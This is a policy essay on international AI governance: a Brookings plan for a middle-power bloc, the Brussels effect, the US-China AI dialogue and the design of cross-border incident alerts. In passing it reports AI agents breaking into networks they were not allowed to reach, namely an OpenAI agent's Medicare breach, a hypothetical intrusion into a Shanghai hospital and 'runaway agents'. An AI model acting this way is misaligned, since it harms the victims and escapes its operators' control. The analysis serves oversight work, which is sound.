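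Brookings proposes what it calls modular sovereignty, a broader partnership among Europe, Japan, South Korea and other middle powers. Members would share expensive resources such as large training runs and computing centres, while each country controlled how it used the results. They would keep buying from American companies but make sure they could switch suppliers. Countries that contributed money, technology or market access would get access in return. Large decisions would need a supermajority, so no single member could block them.

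The main tool would be public purchasing. EU authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services. Committing 1 percent of that to joint AI projects would provide €20 billion, twice the maximum the EU and its members plan to spend on new AI "gigafactories". Brookings wants the participating governments to open these contracts to each other's companies, starting with fields such as robotics and critical infrastructure, where American platforms are less established.

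Europe's joint technology projects have had mixed results. Airbus succeeded because one company was responsible for building aircraft and airlines placed binding orders. Gaia-X, a plan for a European cloud, had a standards association but little capital, and no single party had to deliver a product. It never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies.

Even a successful partnership would depend on the United States for years. Noetra, the Japanese project that Brookings suggests building around, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, and Washington could threaten to delay licences for them. Europe, Japan and South Korea supply machines, materials and memory that American industry needs, but Brookings advises against threatening to withhold them because the resulting confrontation would hurt everyone.

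The Brookings plan is designed for independence and doesn't include safety rules for frontier models. Governments could add some through their contracts, for example by refusing to buy from a developer that won't report serious incidents within 72 hours. This would be easier than LaForge and Orr's proposal to make safety tests a condition of entry to the whole market, because a government can refuse to buy from a developer without banning anyone else from doing so. Trade rules on public purchasing limit discrimination against foreign companies, so safety conditions in these contracts would have to apply to local suppliers too.

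### When different rules help

Cihon, Maas and Kemp argue in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) that a single world body for AI could be slow to create and hard to change. If governments designed it badly, they might be stuck with something worse than a patchwork of rules. They also think that a choice of forums can be useful and that separate bodies sometimes learn to divide the work, and they recommend monitoring whether this happens in AI.

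The agreement between California and New York on what counts as an AI incident is a small example of rules converging without a central body. It is also an easy case, because the two states don't compete militarily and each can regulate companies that sell within its borders.

A large market's rules can spread abroad without any international agreement. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this the Brussels effect. It happens when companies can't afford to lose European customers and find it cheaper to follow the European rule everywhere than to make a separate product. Brookings criticizes Europe's reliance on regulation but accepts that access to the European market has changed how large American technology companies behave.

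Suppose a developer earns $3 billion a year in the EU, a required safety test costs $50 million, and building a separate model for Europe would cost $500 million. The developer will do the test once and sell the same model everywhere, so people in Kenya also benefit from the European rule. If it earned only $30 million a year in the EU, it would probably leave the EU market.

Incident reports don't spread this way. A developer can report a breach to the AI Office in Brussels without telling anyone in Nairobi, and lose no European sales. Large markets can therefore do a lot to improve model testing without an international agreement, but they do little to get warnings to small countries.

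## What can rivals agree on while they compete?

The United States and China restrict each other's access to technology and write different rules for their own companies. But in September 2026 they agreed to keep talking about AI risks and to warn each other about serious incidents. They have not agreed on any limits on what their companies may build.

### What the two governments have promised

US and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch between the technical experts Washington sent and a Chinese delegation that included political and foreign policy officials. Later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes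 that the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of US administration.

China and the United States restarted talks on AI governance during Trump's state visit to Beijing in May 2026, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng lead the talks. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that the two countries held the first session around the time of Xi's visit to Washington in late September.

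Each government then published its own account of what the leaders had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| The new channel is for | SI incidents | AI incidents |

Trump uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, not only for systems far beyond human ability. The White House said the leaders had agreed on the term. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The wording would matter if an official, to avoid sending a warning, argued that a fairly ordinary agent didn't count as "super intelligence".

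The US and Chinese accounts differ more on the purpose of the talks. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also warned against illusions about their differences. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary mentioned neither testing nor human judgement.

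### Did the November session take place?

It is unclear whether the promised November session happened. By 17 November the governments had not announced a date. Two days later, Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen, a meeting that Bessent had said would advance the dialogue. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, but it doesn't mention a separate session of the dialogue.

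American officials announced two further results on 20 November. Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. Bessent told CNBC that the leaders wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI. That would go further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but no written statement from the talks includes it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

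The leaders' next chance to say more is the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December (WLRN, *The G20 summit is coming to Miami*, 2026). Trump says Xi will attend.

### Why neither government wants to slow down

Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. In Shenzhen he opposed any "globalist regulation" that might stifle the technology. His main reason is that the United States is ahead. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that he repeated "Whoever wins SI wins" at the press conference where he announced the guardrails.

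Beijing has not stated its position so bluntly. Xi talks about safety and human control, but he did not ask for slower development at either autumn meeting. Chris McGuire, a former US security official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A freeze at today's level would keep China in second place and conflict with its economic plans, since in 2025 the government set a target of more than 90 percent adoption for AI devices and agents by 2030.

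Guardrails that only required developers to monitor their agents would hardly slow anyone down. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade professor quoted by Global Times, thinks Washington wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its lead. If he is right, the talks can cover accidents and misuse but will not set any limit that would change who is ahead.

### What an alert would require

Suppose an American developer's AI agent breaks into a hospital network in Shanghai by mistake. Chinese security staff see an intrusion from American servers and have to decide whether it is an attack.

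A warning from Washington can help them tell an accident from a deliberate attack. Say they initially put the chance of an accident at 30 percent. They expect Washington to send a warning after 90 percent of real accidents, and to send a false one after 20 percent of deliberate attacks. If a warning arrives, their estimate should rise to 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.14), or about 66 percent. If none arrives, it should fall to 0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 0.56), or about 5 percent.

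The figures are invented, but the 5 percent illustrates a real danger. Once a channel exists, a government that sends no warning looks guilty, even if it didn't know about the incident. OpenAI took almost eight weeks to record the Medicare breach, and the US government can't send a warning about something the developer hasn't noticed.

An alert needs at least five things to work:

| Step | What exists, as far as the public knows |
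|---|---|
| The developer reports to its own government | No general federal duty in the United States, and state law covers only some incidents. China requires reports of larger network security incidents |
| Officials compare the incident with a threshold | No agreed threshold |
| A staffed office warns the other government | A promise to create a channel, with no named office or staff |
| Both sides protect sensitive details | No published rules |
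| The receiving government knows how to respond | No published procedure |

Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that both governments would first need a domestic system that makes large AI companies report serious incidents. China's existing reporting rule was written for attacks on a company's own network and may not cover an AI agent that breaks into someone else's.

Experts also disagree about the threshold. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent that gains unauthorized access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that did to a Chinese ministry what OpenAI's did to Medicare would meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's.

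A low threshold could produce too many warnings, since OpenAI alone has told more than 100 organizations about incidents. If the threshold is high, the warning might come after most of the damage. The governments could avoid this choice by exchanging a weekly list of minor intrusions and calling immediately about anything that affects a hospital, a power grid or a military network. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thinks an incident involving nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

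Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how it protects sensitive information. The Chinese hospital needs to know when the agent got in, which machines it reached and whether it is still running. It doesn't need the model's parameters or the developer's training methods. The hardest detail to share is the weakness the agent used, because the hospital has to know about it to repair it, but Chinese hackers could use it against American hospitals. The sender could warn its own hospitals first, which would delay the warning to the Chinese hospital by a few hours.

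### Compared with the 1963 hotline

Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people have likened the new channel to the Cold War "red telephone". During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The two governments agreed on a direct link the following June. Despite its nickname, the link carried written messages between machines, which gave translators time to get the words right. Operators tested it around the clock.

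President Johnson used the hotline to Moscow in June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*. He said the American aircraft flying towards the area were going to help the ship. An AI alert would have much the same purpose, to explain an event that looks hostile.

The comparison is imperfect. The hotline needed no reporting threshold at first, because the leaders decided for themselves when to write. Only in 1971 did the superpowers agree to notify each other about nuclear accidents that might start a war. They also owned their weapons, so their own officers reported accidents, whereas private companies run most AI agents. A break-in is also much easier to miss than a nuclear explosion.

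A channel is also useless if nobody answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the September agreement included faster work on military crisis communications, which may help. The two governments could also send regular test messages on the AI channel, as the hotline's operators did, to check at almost no cost whether anyone was on duty.

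The dialogue is also vulnerable because its leaders, Bessent and He, are the chief trade negotiators, and the two countries' trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. If the trade talks fail, either government could suspend the AI talks in retaliation. China suspended climate talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. A channel run by technical staff, with its own budget and instructions, would be less exposed to such disputes.

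### What rivals can safely discuss

Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, look for subjects on which joint research would not advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give the partner an opportunity to do harm. They conclude that verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable. Applying their three concerns to the subjects that officials and scholars have proposed gives roughly this picture:

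| Subject | What a rival could gain | Suitable now? |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of terms and incidents | Almost nothing | Yes |
| Parallel crisis exercises | Some idea of how officials would react | Yes, with invented scenarios |
| Verification tools | Knowledge of how to evade them | Yes, but each side has to test them |
| Procedures for testing models | Little | Yes |
| Questions from tests of dangerous abilities | Material to train on | Mostly no |
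| Methods for controlling agents | Possibly more capable models | Case by case |

"Testing practices", the subject Bessent named, fits in more than one row. A developer can explain how long it tests a model and who decides on its release without revealing much. The questions in a virology test are more sensitive, because another developer could train a model on them and the answers might help an attacker. Test scores would show a rival where a model is weak.

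Chinese scholars have suggested a similarly narrow agenda. One of them, quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina, considers a sweeping framework unrealistic and prefers exchanges on safety evaluation, scenario exercises, common terms and communication about incidents. She also warns that a malfunctioning AI system could look like a deliberate attack. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the easiest way to start is to discuss how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home.

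IFP is more ambitious and wants Washington to use the dialogue to write joint guidelines for periods when AI capabilities grow very fast, and to prepare ways of verifying compliance. Preparing to verify compliance doesn't commit either side to a limit, so Trump could accept the work without giving up his objection to slowing down. But Chinese officials might suspect that a limit would follow as soon as the verification tools were ready.

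Misuse by terrorists and criminals looks like the easiest subject to agree on, because neither the US nor China wants them to have dangerous models. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Bessent has suggested discussing how to keep cyber and biological weapons capabilities away from such groups. Agreement is harder on open-weight models. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI, so a duty to test such models before release would fall heavily on Chinese companies.

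The best-known agent failures, on the other hand, have involved American developers, so at first a fast warning system would mostly carry American companies' reports of their own failures. That suggests an exchange in which the United States makes its companies report runaway agents and China makes its companies test open-weight models for dangerous abilities before publishing them. Each government would ask its own industry for something that protects people in both countries. Neither government has proposed this, but it would be easier than an agreement on chips because neither side would have to hand over technology.

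### A design with three layers

Two governments can't write rules for everyone, but they don't need to wait for everyone either. The main proposals for a bloc, a universal arrangement and a bilateral channel could fit together like this:

| Members | What they promise |
|---|---|
| All states | Keep an office that receives warnings, pass on warnings from developers at home, make serious AI misuse a crime and help investigate it |
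| Blocs of willing states | Test frontier models before release, supervise agents, allow outside audits, share early access for cyberdefence |
| The United States and China | Send direct alerts, compare testing procedures, develop verification tools together |

The universal list is short so that poor countries can afford to comply with it. The bloc's rules can be much stricter because only willing states join. The bilateral layer has few members, but they include the two governments that could mistake an accident for an attack and start a war.

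No government has adopted this as a single plan, though parts of it exist. In *Beyond the AI arms race*, Turbov (2026) thinks something like it is already growing without a plan. His team analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies and found that the bodies agreed on the goals of AI rules, such as accountability and data protection, but chose different methods. For example, APEC economies rely on officials to approve AI-assisted decisions, while ASEAN, the Southeast Asian group, requires organizations to tell people when AI affects a decision about them. Turbov calls such methods functionally equivalent, and sees an advantage in having many bodies because others can continue when politics blocks one.

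The finding is encouraging about goals but offers little evidence about the risks in dispute here. Most of the shared priorities he lists have little to do with rogue agents or pathogens, and agreeing on a goal in a document is easier than paying for it. He also attributes the agreement to shared problems rather than negotiation, which is only partly convincing because these bodies have overlapping members and copy each other's texts. For example, he notes that the G20 endorsed the OECD principles.

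### Do the layers help each other?

Having several channels protects against one of them failing, but they all depend on the developer reporting the incident to its government. Suppose a developer reports half of its serious incidents, and each channel then has an independent 60 percent chance of getting the warning to the victim.

| Reporting by developers | One channel | Two channels | Three channels |
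|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 42% | 47% |
| 80% | 48% | 67% | 75% |

One channel with good reporting does slightly better than three with poor reporting. A domestic duty to report is therefore more useful than another international forum, at least until most developers comply with it.

The layers can also support each other. If the US and China agreed on a definition of a serious incident, the universal list could use it, and developers would need only one form. IFP wants countries with national AI institutes to work together on guidelines and verification. Those countries could then use and improve drafts from the US-China talks.

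But they can weaken each other too. A government could use the short universal list as an excuse to refuse anything stricter, unless blocs gave no credit for it. Three sets of meetings would also strain countries with few AI specialists.

Chip controls are the most obvious conflict between a bloc and a bilateral channel. The American rule on remote access came out three days before the Shenzhen meeting, but the leaders still met and discussed AI. This is some evidence that trade restrictions and alerts can coexist. Joint work on verification would be more fragile, because Chinese officials would have to trust American engineers with details of data centres that Washington is trying to keep small.

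Secrecy causes a less obvious conflict. An alert between the two powers might describe an agent that has also reached a hospital in Kenya. If both governments treat the alert as confidential, Kenya won't hear about it.

### A deal between two

Some critics fear that a bilateral deal would sideline everyone else. They can cite Trump's remark on 20 November that the guardrails would be for "the two of us". Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, had reported in July that the US government was hollowing out the G20's agenda and saw the summit partly as a setting for a meeting with Xi. Countries such as India and Brazil may then attend the summit without taking part in the negotiations between the US and China.

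Turbov objects that talk of a two-player race makes Western governments overlook the rules that other states are writing, and give up influence to whoever hosts the discussions. A more practical objection is that Washington and Beijing could choose terms that suit them. They might set the alert threshold so high that their own companies rarely had to report, or agree to leave open-weight models unregulated even though other countries suffer from their misuse.

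China says it wants to avoid this. Its foreign ministry described the talks with Washington as an "important pathway" for global AI governance and repeated that the UN should have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak. But China can say both without giving up much as long as the UN has no power over Chinese developers.

Defenders of bilateral talks can answer that better supervision of American and Chinese agents would protect Kenya too, and that waiting for 193 states to agree would leave everyone less safe. They are right about supervision, but warnings would help Kenya only if Kenya received them.

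In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Mexico and other states without nuclear weapons then won stronger promises on civilian nuclear technology and a duty to negotiate towards disarmament, but they could not remove the treaty's division between states with nuclear weapons and states without them. Other countries would probably also find it easier to add to an AI agreement drafted by two rivals than to change its basic structure, so they have a reason to get involved before the threshold and the reporting form are final.

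They could start by asking for one clause. If either government learned through the channel that an incident had reached a third country, it would have to tell that country as soon as it told the other power. It would not have to share more technical detail than the alert already contained. Australia would have a strong case for proposing this clause because it waited 83 days for an email about Medicare.
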